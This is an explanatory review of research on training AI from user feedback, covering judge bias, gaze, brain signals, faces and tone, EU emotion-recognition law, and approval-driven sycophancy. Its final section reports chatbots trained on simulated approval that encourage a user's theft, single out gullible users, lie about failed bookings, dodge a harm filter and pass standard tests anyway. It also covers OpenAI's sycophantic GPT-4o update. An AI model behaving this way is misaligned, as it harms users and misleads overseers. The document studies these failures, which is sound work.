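AlpacaEval, MT-Bench, WildBench and the user-based evaluation by Jin and colleagues all rely on LLM judges, which are language models that grade or compare answers. Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that these judges are biased against answers that use people's remarks, and that this bias explains much of why earlier results were disappointing.

They collected 1,000 remarks from real conversations and had two models revise the criticised answers, both with and without seeing the remark. One judge checked whether each revision addressed the remark. In a separate comparison, a judge saw the conversation and both revisions, but not the remark, and chose the better revision.

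| | Gemini 3 Flash (large) | Qwen3-8B (small) |
|---|---|---|
| Issue fixed without the remark | 70% | 26% |
| Issue fixed with the remark | 89% | 53% |
| Judge preferred the revision made with the remark | 32.5% | 35.0% |
| Judge preferred the revision made without it | 55.4% | 51.8% |
| Judge preferred the revision made with the remark, when only that one fixed the issue | 34% | 54% |

In the 215 cases in the last row, the large model fixed the issue only when it had the remark, yet the judge chose the revision made with the remark only about a third of the time. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that revisions made without a remark contained more style changes. They suspect that judges reward polish and tend to miss faults that a similar model couldn't find on its own.

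Part of the first result is true almost by definition. On real conversations, success means doing what the user's remark asked, so a model that has read the remark has an advantage. Obeying a wrong remark would still count as a success.

The measure is also unreliable on real conversations. Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared 63 of its verdicts with human judgments and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If the judge and the person each answered "fixed" 80% of the time, for example, they would agree on 68% of cases by chance, and a kappa of 0.24 would mean they agreed on about 76%. Some of the 215 cases in which only one revision was judged to have fixed the issue may therefore be mistakes.

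An experiment with planted errors avoids both problems. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took good answers to 500 hard questions and had a model insert one error at a time, for example by swapping a cause and its effect. Simulated users then pointed out the errors in the resulting 2,000 answers. Agreement with human judgment was much higher in this experiment, with a kappa of 0.81. Remarks that included the fix raised the share of corrected answers from 86.3% to 95.6% for the large model and from 49.2% to 80.8% for the small one. Remarks that only said something was wrong raised it to 89.7% and 59.5%, respectively.

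The judge was still unreliable. When only the revision that the large model made with the remark had removed the planted error, the judge preferred that revision 54.6% of the time. But when it compared the original answer with the faulty copy, it chose the original at least 96% of the time. The judge could evidently detect the error when nothing else differed, but often missed it or gave it too little weight when the answers differed in other ways.

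So the bias seems real, and it weakens one of Liu and colleagues' results. They used a reward model to compare GPT-4o-mini's new answers, and those that used the user's complaint beat those that ignored it only 19% of the time. This rose to 48% when the reward model could also read the complaint. Much of the apparent failure therefore came from hiding the user's request from the reward model, but using the complaint gave no advantage even when the request was visible.

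The bias doesn't so easily explain why using complaints helped on MT-Bench and hurt on WildBench, because the same judge graded both with the same instructions. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested only revision. They expect their findings to hold for training, but a model can fix an answer after reading a complaint without learning to avoid the fault next time. Their results are a good reason to check future training experiments with known errors or with people who have read the remarks. Careful human comparison will be hard, since the study's annotators found the long answers very difficult to compare.

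### General faults and personal taste

Training on a clear, sincere and correct remark can still make a model's answers worse for other users. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a language model to classify whether each complaint should change the answer for everyone who asks the same question. The model classified 47.9% of complaints this way, and a human checker agreed with 86% of its decisions. The rest were specific to one user, such as a request for a vegan recipe. When Jin and colleagues summarised the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users, 50% preferred expansive answers and 36% concise ones, so a model that learns one default length from all their complaints will annoy a large minority.

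Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, split each user message into separate points and classify each by how it relates to the original request. Suppose a user asks for a summary of at most 100 words and gets 150 words with a wrong date. The user replies that the summary is too long and the date is wrong, and asks for a cooking analogy in the summary and a separate poem. The complaints about length and date are each a "Fix", because every correct answer to the original request must get both right. The cooking analogy is a "Spec", a refinement that may suit this occasion, because only some correct answers contain one. The request for a poem is a "Null", because it contains no information about how to improve the summary.

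On real conversations, Qwen3-8B sorted 19% of the points as Fix, 43% as Spec and 38% as Null. Li and colleagues use only the Fixes to change the model's default behaviour, with SDPO. A second component, trained on the Specs, reads the request and the default answer, then either leaves the answer alone or suggests a specific change.

With real remarks, this method raised the scores of the 14-billion-parameter model Ministral3 by about 3.8 points on IFEval and 2.5 on AlpacaEval. When Li and colleagues trained the default behaviour on Fixes and Specs together, each gain shrank by about two points. The second component also had to learn from examples when an answer needed no change. Without those examples, the IFEval score fell from 69.7% to 57.6%, well below the model's starting score.

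Li and colleagues' study also suggests caution about tests with simulated users. They had a model check whether remarks were relevant, identified a problem, and were specific enough to act on. Simulated users gave fully usable feedback on 97% of tasks, compared with 50% for real users. Kleine Buening and colleagues tested personalisation only with simulated users, who may be much more consistent than real people. After 50 exchanges with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, their model beat its original version more than 85% of the time, and it adapted quickly when they reversed the user's preferences.

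A model can adapt to each user's taste without changing the weights that all users share. Jin and colleagues added a persona to the prompt, which made their trained model's answers more personal, although the model followed instructions slightly less well. *UPSHIFT* (2026) uses a person's past remarks to steer the model's internal activity when it answers that person, and leaves its weights unchanged. Mistaken or malicious remarks therefore harm only the answers given to the person who made them.

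Remarks about general faults still have to go into the shared model, and somebody has to decide which are right. Wang, Su and colleagues (2026) call this the "Signal-or-Noise Dilemma" in *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs*. They have the model predict what a good answer needs, then measure how far the user's remark is from that prediction. A remark close to the prediction is probably sound, but one far from it may be either new information or a mistake, and the model can't distinguish the two.

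Bayes' rule shows the difference. Let α be the share of remarks that are sound, and let P_S and P_N be the probabilities that a sound remark and a noisy one have a gap of a given size:

P(noise | gap) = (1 − α) · P_N / [α · P_S + (1 − α) · P_N]

Suppose 70% of remarks are sound, and sound remarks are ten times as likely as noisy ones to have a small gap. Then only about 4% of the small-gap remarks are noisy. If sound and noisy remarks are equally likely to have a large gap, 30% of the large-gap remarks are noisy, the same share as among all remarks, so a large gap doesn't help developers identify the noisy ones.

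This complicates Don-Yehiya and colleagues' argument, because the remarks they value most identify faults the model couldn't have found alone, which are the hardest for it to verify. Wang and colleagues train the model directly only on groups of remarks with small gaps, and keep the result only if it passes a further check. They use the other groups to train a separate critic that suggests changes to a draft. A mistaken remark in those groups can't alter the model's own weights, but the critic may still repeat it as advice.

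## Can gaze, voices, faces and brain signals be read reliably?

Researchers have trained systems on gaze, faces, voices and brain activity, although a glance or a frown is much vaguer than a chat remark. Gaze mostly shows what a person is attending to. Someone staring at a cup may want it or may be worried that it will fall, so gaze is better suited to showing a learner which part of a scene matters. An expression, a tone of voice or the brain's response to a mistake is closer to a reward because it may show approval or disapproval, but it often doesn't show what the person is reacting to.

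### Reading patterns as a sign of preference

Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing Eye to AI*, nevertheless used gaze to improve a reward model for chatbots. Their method has four steps:

1. A network trained on recordings of people reading predicts how long a reader would spend on each word of a prompt and answer. A second version also predicts measures such as how often the eyes stop there.
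2. A small network converts these predictions into the same kind of vectors that a language model uses to represent words.
3. The reward model receives these vectors along with the text.
4. It then learns from people's choices between two answers in the usual way.

The researchers predicted gaze instead of tracking anyone's eyes. The table shows how often each reward model picked the answer that people had preferred in two public datasets. Random guessing would be right half the time. The gaze columns show the best of several versions.

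| Base model | OASST1, text only | OASST1, with gaze | HelpSteer2, text only | HelpSteer2, with gaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 65.9% | 70.2% | 54.7% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 65.5% | 71.5% | 53.3% | 62.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 66.3% | 71.0% | 54.1% | 58.7% |

Accuracy rose by four to nine percentage points. On a third test, RewardBench, the Mistral model's accuracy rose from 41.2% to 60.5%, but it had started below what guessing would achieve.

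These gains are real but hard to interpret, because the predicted gaze is calculated from text that the reward model reads anyway. If X is the text, g(X) the predicted gaze and Y the person's preference, then

I(Y; X, g(X)) = I(Y; X)

where I is the amount of information that one thing gives about another. So the predictions contain nothing new about what anyone thought of the answer. They can still help a reward model that has only about 6,000 comparisons to learn from, by pointing out which words readers tend to dwell on. The extra trainable network may also have helped, and a comparison with a text-only model can't separate these explanations. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues leave it to future work to find out whether the better reward model produces a better chatbot.

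Measured gaze contains only a little information about preferences. For *OASST-ETC Dataset* (2025), Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues tracked the eyes of 24 people as they compared pairs of chatbot answers. Participants spent longer per word on the answers that the dataset's original annotators had rated lower, by about 0.2 standard deviations on average. If the differences follow a bell curve, choosing the answer with the shorter reading time per word would pick the preferred one in about 58% of pairs. Preferred answers were also much longer, and people may skim long answers, so part of the difference may reflect length rather than quality.

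The researchers repeated the analysis with one of the gaze predictors from the earlier study. The difference in reading time shrank to 0.12 standard deviations and was no longer statistically significant for the answers that all three assigned readers annotated the same way. Predicted gaze therefore seems to lose part of an already weak signal.

### Showing a robot where to look

Gaze is more promising when a robot learns by imitation, because it then matters what the demonstrator was paying attention to. A network trained to predict an expert's action from what the expert saw can easily rely on the wrong clue. Suppose the training videos for a self-driving car show a dashboard indicator that lights up whenever the driver brakes. The network may learn to brake when the indicator is on, instead of when the traffic light is red.

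Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, used experts' eye movements to prevent such mistakes. They turned each expert's gaze into a map of the image that is bright where the expert looked and fainter where the expert had just looked or was about to look. They then penalised the network if its own internal activity was concentrated elsewhere:

training loss = error in predicting the action + λ · (activity map − gaze map)²

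Here λ sets how much the gaze counts. The finished agent doesn't need an eye tracker.

Across 15 Atari games, this method scored an average of 13% higher than plain imitation. The lead grew to 27% when the researchers displayed the previous action on the screen as a misleading clue. In a driving simulator, the driving score improved by about 8% on both familiar and unfamiliar routes. However, scores fell in three of the 15 ordinary games. The conditions were favourable, because the researchers told the experts to look only at the monitor and discarded episodes in which someone got distracted. They warn that gaze may be much noisier when a demonstrator works in an open room.

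Results on physical robots are more mixed. Chuang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Look, Focus, Act*, had an operator control a two-armed robot through a headset that tracked the operator's eyes. The robot learned to predict where the operator would look and to process only that part of the image in fine detail. This reduced the number of image patches from 324 to 20 and made training about seven times faster. In simulation, it also raised success at threading a needle from 84% to 92%. On the real robot, success was about the same with and without gaze:

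| Task | Whole image in detail | Detail only near predicted gaze |
|---|---|---|
| Ball into a hoop | 64% | 62% |
| Ball into a hoop, cluttered table | 48% | 56% |
| Toothbrush into a hole | 24% | 18% |
| Toothbrush into a hole, cluttered table | 18% | 14% |

Each figure comes from 50 attempts, so no difference exceeds four attempts. The clear benefit was cheaper computing.

These results may be mixed partly because people look at different things depending on how they control the robot. Ishida, Matsubara and colleagues (2025), in *Where Do Humans Look When Demonstrating to Robots?*, asked eight people to move cutlery in four ways: with their bare hands, a hand-held gripper, a robot arm they moved directly, and an arm that copied their movements from a distance. With the remote arm, people looked less at the cutlery and its destination and more at the gripper. The researchers then trained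 robots on one set of demonstrations and varied only where the gaze data came from. Each figure in the table is the success rate over 16 attempts.

| Source of gaze | Pick up | Put down | Pick up, with distracting objects | Put down, with distracting objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 94% | 19% | 38% |
| Bare hands | 75% | 100% | 69% | 81% |
| Hand-held gripper | 75% | 31% | 75% | 19% |
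| Arm moved directly | 38% | 63% | 31% | 50% |
| Remote arm | 0% | 19% | 0% | 19% |

Gaze from people using their bare hands helped a great deal, especially among distracting objects, but gaze from people operating the remote arm was much worse than none. Ishida and colleagues suggest that people watch a remote arm because they can't feel where it is. The robot's joints already provide the arm's position, so this gaze adds little. Asking participants to look at the objects shifted their gaze back toward the objects, but feedback is no longer effortless when people have to control where they look.

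As with chatbots, some researchers predict gaze instead of recording it. In *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, Pani and Yang (2026) ran a gaze predictor on existing robot videos and trained a robot model to match its attention to the predictions. The model's success rate on one set of simulated tasks rose from 85.9% to 95.5%. This suggests that general knowledge of where people look is useful to a robot, but no person gave the robot feedback.

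People can also use gaze to point. In *Gaze2Act* (2026), a humanoid robot follows a person's live gaze to work out which of several similar objects they mean and where to grasp it. The method outperformed earlier ones on 16 real-robot tasks. When someone asks for "the cup" and looks at the one on the left, their gaze completes the instruction, so the robot doesn't have to guess whether they approve of what it's doing.

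### The brain's response to a mistake

Brain signals come closer to a judgement, because the electrical activity on a person's scalp changes in a characteristic way when they notice an error. Electrodes can record this activity as an electroencephalogram (EEG). *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* (Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy, 2026) describes a negative peak about 80 milliseconds after a person makes a mistake, followed by a larger positive wave at 200 to 500 milliseconds. Seeing that something has gone wrong produces a similar response. These *error-related potentials* are involuntary, so in principle a robot could learn from someone who just watches it.

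In *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning* (Kim, Kirchner and colleagues, 2017), a simulated robot had to learn live which action each human gesture called for, using the watching person's error responses as its reward. With seven participants, the system detected these responses with a balanced accuracy of 91%, which is the average of its accuracy on errors and on correct actions. This was accurate enough for the robot to learn, and the researchers then tested the method on a real robot.

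#### From a probability to a reward

More recent experiments tried a harder task. Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a can and carry it past obstacles. They used existing EEG recordings from 12 people who had watched a robot make mistakes. A neural network, the decoder, takes two seconds of EEG and estimates the probability p that the person perceived an error. The reward from the brain signal is then

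r = 1 − p

The arm gets 0.2 if the decoder is 80% sure the person saw an error, and 0.9 if it is 10% sure. The researchers multiply this number by a weight and add it to a basic reward, which rises when the arm finishes the task and falls when it hits something.

For most participants, the decoder was right 70–90% of the time, although for some it was barely better than chance. In the last third of training, success rates were:

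| Reward | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Basic reward only | 0% |
| Basic reward plus brain signal | 39% |
| Basic reward plus hand-written reward for staying near a good path | 54% |

Kim, Shin and Lee say the brain signal performed comparably to the hand-written reward. Its performance was 15 points lower, but results varied so much between runs that the true gap could be much smaller or larger. A hand-written reward requires an engineer who already knows a good path, so a brain signal that came close without such an engineer would be useful.

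Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, used the same recordings on a similar task with longer training. They changed the reward to 0.5 − p, so that a likely error now lowers the arm's reward. The success rate was 22% without the brain signal and 37% when the signal had a weight of 0.3, but it fell to 14% at a weight of 0.5. The arm also had the fewest collisions at that weight, and the researchers suspect that it had become too cautious to finish the task. The first study had found the best results at a weight of 0.7, the highest it tested. The two studies used different formulas and training lengths, so their results don't strictly contradict each other, but they offer little guidance on how much weight to give the signal.

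These papers are best treated as one line of work, along with Kim's master's thesis, *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025), which repeats much of the first paper's text. They all use brain recordings from the same 12 people, who never saw the simulated arm. The recordings captured responses to a different robot, so the researchers needed a rule for matching them to the arm's movements, which neither paper explains. If a program checked whether the arm had made a mistake and then played a matching recording, the brain signal was a noisy copy of the program's result. If the recordings played in order, they contained no information about the arm, and the improvement must have some other cause. The experiments may show that a learner can tolerate a decoder's errors, but they don't show that the arm learned from people's reactions to it.

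#### Outside the laboratory

Achanccaray and colleagues found 13 studies that used error responses in work with robots, all of them in laboratories. Average detection accuracy ranged from 54% to 87.2%. In most of the studies, researchers programmed the robot to make mistakes in 20–35% of trials. A useful household robot would make far fewer, which makes each detection less trustworthy. Let e be the share of actions that are errors, and suppose a decoder is right 80% of the time for both errors and correct actions. The chance that a detected error is real is

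0.8e / [0.8e + 0.2(1 − e)]

If 30% of a robot's actions are errors, 63% of detections are correct. If only 2% are errors, about 8% of detections are correct, so if the robot stopped at every detection, about 92% of its stops would be unnecessary. Averaging over many repetitions helps with random false alarms, but some detection errors are systematic and would remain.

One of them is inattention. Two of the studies that Achanccaray and colleagues review found weaker error responses when participants were bored or busy with mental arithmetic. A decoder would then probably detect fewer errors, so under either reward formula the robot would receive more reward when its owner was inattentive.

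People also produce error responses to their own mistakes, so a robot that shares a task with someone has to work out whose mistake caused the response. The response partly reflects surprise. In one experiment, it was weaker when the robot arm behaved more predictably, which participants also preferred. A robot might therefore be penalized for discovering a better but unfamiliar way to load a dishwasher.

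A less ambitious use of error responses is to correct one mistake at a time. Xavier Fidêncio, Klaes and Iossifidis (2022), in *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces*, found that more studies had used error responses for immediate correction than for learning. In a drilling task that Achanccaray and colleagues describe, detecting an error response let a supervisor correct the robot's choice with a hand gesture. The robot ended up with the right target 97.3% of the time, but the EEG decoder, tested on only two people, averaged about 54%, so the high success rate was probably due mostly to the gestures.

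#### Measuring blood oxygen

Another group records brain activity with functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which shines light through the scalp to measure changes in blood oxygen. *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance* (2025) proposes fNIRS as a source of feedback that people don't have to give deliberately. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025), models could distinguish several levels of an agent's performance from the brain signals of people who were only watching. *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (Santaniello, Brower and colleagues, 2026) then used recorded signals to adjust how a simulated robot learned from its ordinary rewards, and learning improved. Because the robot still received those rewards, this is evidence for brain signals as a supplement to them. Blood oxygen changes several seconds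 after the brain activity that causes it, which makes it harder to tell which action a person was responding to.

### Tone of voice

The evidence on tone of voice is limited, though one early experiment used it as a reward. In *Learning to Refine Behavior Using Prosodic Feedback* (2007), Elizabeth Kim and Brian Scassellati taught a humanoid robot to wave. A classifier used prosody (features such as pitch and loudness) to sort a tutor's remarks into approval and disapproval, and reinforcement learning adjusted the size and speed of the wave until it suited the tutor.

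This shows that a robot can learn something from tone, but under easy conditions. The robot had only two numbers to learn, the tutors were deliberately teaching, and the researchers had trained the classifier on each tutor's own voice. A robot that learned from an owner's sigh would need to recognise disapproval in someone who wasn't talking to it. If the owner does speak to the robot, the words usually reveal more than the tone. Tone would be most useful when it contradicts the words, as in a sarcastic "great job", but misreading it would also do the most damage then.

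### Do faces show what people think?

A system can learn people's judgements from their faces only if facial expressions reveal those judgements. The best-known theory that they do comes from the psychologist Paul Ekman. *From seeing to showing* recounts his argument that people everywhere recognise the same facial expressions of basic emotions such as happiness, anger and fear.

Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues challenged this assumption in a large review, *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019). They found that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But the way people express the same emotion varies widely with culture and situation, and even between people in the same situation. A scowl can also accompany several emotions, or none. For example, someone watching a robot thread a needle may scowl in concentration.

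Later work supports parts of both positions. In *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, people in North America, Europe and Japan watched 2,185 emotional videos. When averaged over many viewers, facial movements predicted reported feelings very well, and the movements had largely the same meaning in each culture. But individual viewers varied widely, and many expressions were subtler in Japan. Facial movements are therefore probably more useful to an advertiser, who can average over thousands of faces, than to a household robot that may have only one owner to watch.

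Some judgements may never show on the face. According to *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions*, emotions such as regret and envy seem to have no distinctive facial expression, and whether an emotion has one depends on what our ancestors gained or lost by showing it. People also have reasons to hide what they feel. An employee, for example, may not want to be seen scowling at a robot the boss has just bought. Straulino, Scarpazza and Sartori (2023), in *What is missing in the study of emotion expression?*, write that people express emotions with the whole body, so a camera pointed only at the face misses some of the evidence.

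#### Predicting outcomes instead of emotions

Researchers who train robots on reactions can reply that they don't need to name anyone's emotions. Cui and colleagues' taxi system linked facial expressions directly to money gained or lost. If an owner laughs whenever the robot drops something, the robot could learn that this person's laughter is a bad sign.

This is a good reply to much of Barrett and colleagues' criticism, and some psychology research supports it. *Beyond Valence and Arousal* describes studies in which people from different cultures labelled facial expressions in their own words. They disagreed about which emotion a face showed but agreed on how pleasant and how intense it was. Pleasantness is most of what a learner needs to infer a reward. *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference* (Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues, 2019) describes a theory in which parts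 of an expression come directly from how the person evaluates an event. If that theory is right, predicting outcomes from faces may be closer to how expressions work than predicting emotions.

The reply still leaves problems. Some people's faces may hardly differ between good and bad outcomes, in which case no mapping could reliably tell the outcomes apart. A mapping learned from one group may also fail for another, so the robot would need examples from its own owner, in situations where it already knows whether things went well.

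The second problem is timing. An error response in the brain comes within about half a second, but facial reactions to the taxi could begin a few seconds before or after an event. A robot arm that makes ten small movements a second makes dozens in a few seconds, so it is hard to tell which one a reaction is about. Reactions to a clear event, such as a crash, are much easier to use than reactions to a movement that was slightly too fast.

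Finally, people react to other things, such as their phones. If the timing of these reactions is unrelated to what the robot does, they only add noise. They do more harm if they coincide with particular actions. If a robot always vacuums during the evening news and its owner frowns at the news, it might learn that the owner dislikes vacuuming.

How much such mistakes matter depends on how the robot uses the reaction. If it responds to a scowl by asking "Was that wrong?", a misreading wastes a few seconds of its owner's time. But a misread scowl that the robot treats as a reward signal changes its future behaviour, and the owner may never find out why.

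### Consent and the law

People can decide not to type a comment, but they can't easily suppress an involuntary reaction, so consent matters more for cameras and electrodes than for chat. It is also harder to get, because an owner who agrees to be filmed can't consent for guests.

The European Union regulates some of these systems through its Artificial Intelligence Act, which it adopted in 2024. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data, which includes data about their faces and other physical or behavioural characteristics. It has three main sets of rules for such systems:

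- **A ban at work and in education.** Since February 2025, nobody may sell or use AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces or educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.
- **High-risk duties elsewhere.** Emotion recognition remains legal in other settings, such as the home, but the Act lists it as high-risk. Providers must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep technical documentation and allow for human oversight. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.
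- **A duty to inform.** The Act requires those who use emotion recognition to tell the people exposed to it, with an exception for some law enforcement, and to follow data protection law. The original start date for this duty was also August 2026.

The Act's preamble justifies the ban partly on scientific grounds similar to Barrett and colleagues' conclusions, namely that emotional expression varies considerably between cultures and situations, and even within one person. The preamble also cites the imbalance of power at work and in education, where people may find it hard to refuse.

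A robot that predicts outcomes instead of emotions may still fall under these rules. The preamble says that detecting an obvious expression, such as a frown or a smile, doesn't count as emotion recognition unless the system uses it to infer an emotion. A manufacturer could argue that its robot predicts task outcomes from frowns without inferring an emotion. But the preamble's examples of emotions include satisfaction, which is very close to what such a robot estimates. This could determine whether a factory robot that learns from workers' faces is legal.

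An error-related potential is a brain signal that shows someone noticed a mistake, which is arguably not an emotion. A robot that uses gaze to work out which cup someone wants doesn't infer an emotion either, so the workplace ban probably doesn't apply to it. But it does infer an intention, and the Act's definition of emotion recognition includes intentions, so on a literal reading the duty to inform people could still apply.

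## Does training on user approval produce flattery and manipulation?

Training on user approval has produced both flattery and manipulation in experiments with simulated users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot model that already avoided most harmful answers, and rewarded it for pleasing simulated users.

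### Training a chatbot to please simulated users

The researchers built four settings in which users might approve of something harmful:

| Setting | Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A user describes a temptation, such as gambling or theft | Encourage it |
| Booking | The booking tool fails, but the user can't see the error | Claim success, ignore the error or talk the user out of booking |
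| Advice | A user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users try it |
| Politics | A user's question reveals their opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

In each round of training, the model talked to users played by a second language model, which also rated the answers from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-ups and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-downs. They then trained the model to make answers like the approved ones more likely and answers like the rejected ones less likely, using a method that needs only individually labelled answers.

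Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. One simulated user, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards, was thinking of taking medication from work and selling it. The trained model called the plan clever, described the theft as borrowing against future winnings and told her how to keep anyone from noticing.

At first, every user rewarded such answers, which is unrealistic for therapy. The researchers therefore made only some users "gameable", meaning they would reward harmful encouragement. The model saw a short note about each user, which described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Training favours this because it gains extra approval from the 2% without displeasing the other 98%.

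The model learned to identify gameable users even when the note didn't mention gullibility and distinguished them only by a preference for red over blue. When the opening information was identical for everyone, the model had to identify them from the conversation and made more mistakes. In that case, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with other users.

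Standard tests for *sycophancy* (telling people what they want to hear at the expense of truth or their interests) often showed little change, even in models that had learned to exploit every user. When 2% of users were gameable, the tests showed no difference. Averages over ordinary prompts are bad at detecting behaviour that a model shows only with a few people.

As a safeguard, Williams and colleagues added examples of safe behaviour, which made up as much as 75% of the training data. This did little to reduce harmful answers in the therapy setting, but it improved scores on the standard tests, so the model looked safer than it was.

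They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but none of the four versions worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to raise doubts about the trip instead, for example by mentioning the weather. GPT-4o-mini missed many of these cases even though it could see the failed booking. In the therapy setting, it caught most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned to encourage harm by training on the borderline ones that remained.

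This is strong evidence that approval training can cause manipulation, because the researchers compared the same model before and after training. It doesn't show how often this would happen with real users, because the researchers wrote the instructions that made some simulated users reward harm, and the booking tool failed every time. Williams and colleagues found similar behaviour in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but all the models tested date from 2024. Newer models may be better at recognising manipulation, carrying it out, or both.

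Simulated audiences have had a similar effect on persuasive writing. In *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), optimising models for sales raised sales by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%. Optimising them for votes raised vote share by 4.9% and disinformation by 22.3%. The deception increased even though the models had explicit instructions to be truthful.

### Hearts from real users

Users of Meta's chatbot can attach a heart to an answer, and they do so for about one in 1,000. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict these hearts. They then trained three versions of a chatbot on rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts, giving the predicted hearts a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

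| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase means roughly 128 hearts per 100,000 answers instead of 100. The model had learned to say goodbye because users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye in every message, even when the user hadn't finished.

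This is feedback gaming with real users, though in a fairly harmless form. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, and the model's tone became more cheerful. Han and colleagues measured the change in tone, but not whether the model became more likely to endorse false beliefs or bad decisions.

According to *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), training models to sound warm raised their error rate by about 8 percentage points. The increase was 11 points when the user stated a belief.

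### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on April 24 and 25, 2025, when about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memories of earlier conversations and more recent data. Each change looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

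An invented example shows how adding a reward for user approval could favor flattery. Suppose an honest answer beats a flattering one by 1 point on the main signal but loses by 2 points on users' ratings. If the main signal has a weight of 0.8 and the ratings 0.2, the honest answer leads by 0.4. Changing only the weights, to 0.6 and 0.4, puts the flattering answer ahead by 0.2.

Before the release, OpenAI's automatic tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI decided to trust the users' response. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

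OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and give more weight to testers' impressions. It also committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if users liked the model in trials.

The incident doesn't prove that training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings makes models flatter people, though it is often cited as proof. OpenAI changed several things at once and has not published a comparison with and without the new reward. It says only that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift. The incident is better evidence that a trial measuring whether users like a model can't detect when the model has become too agreeable.

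### When optimisation raises agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on a reward makes a model agree more with users' false beliefs. They start from an idealised form of RLHF, which changes the probability of each answer as follows:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β·r)

Here r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the training. Suppose a user says something false and the model agrees 20% of the time. If every agreeing answer scores one point higher than every correction, training raises the rate of agreement to 40% when β is 1 and to 65% when β is 2. If corrections score one point higher instead, training with β = 1 lowers the rate from 20% to 8%.

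Real answers of each kind earn a range of rewards. Agreement rises exactly when

average of e^(β·r) over agreeing answers > average of e^(β·r) over corrections

When training is weak, this amounts to comparing the average rewards. When it is strong, a few very high rewards can matter more than the average. Suppose every correction gets a reward of 0.5, while nine in ten agreeing answers get 0 and the tenth gets 3. Corrections have the higher average, and weak training (β = 0.1) lowers the share of agreeing answers from 20% to 19.8%. Stronger training (β = 1) raises it to 31%. A developer who tested only weak training could therefore miss the increase.

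In the Bradley–Terry model, the reward favours agreement when the average log-odds that raters choose an agreeing answer over a correction are positive. Strong rejections weigh heavily in this average. For example, if agreeing answers win 55% of the votes in nine pairs out of ten but only 5% in the tenth, the average is slightly negative, so the reward favours corrections. Raters who mildly enjoy flattery but firmly reject its worst forms may therefore still produce a sound reward model.

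Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favor agreeing with a user's mistake. For each question that contained a mistake, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for about 30–40% of questions. When they used a reward model to pick the best of several answers, sycophancy rose on those questions as the number of candidates grew, and fell on the rest. Training on approval can therefore make a model more honest in some conversations and less honest in others.

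They also suspect that reward models become more sycophantic when people rate answers to their own prompts. A rater who shares a misconception in the prompt will tend to prefer an answer that confirms it, and the person who wrote the prompt is especially likely to share it. They haven't tested this, but if it is true, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users are riskier than ratings from independent annotators.

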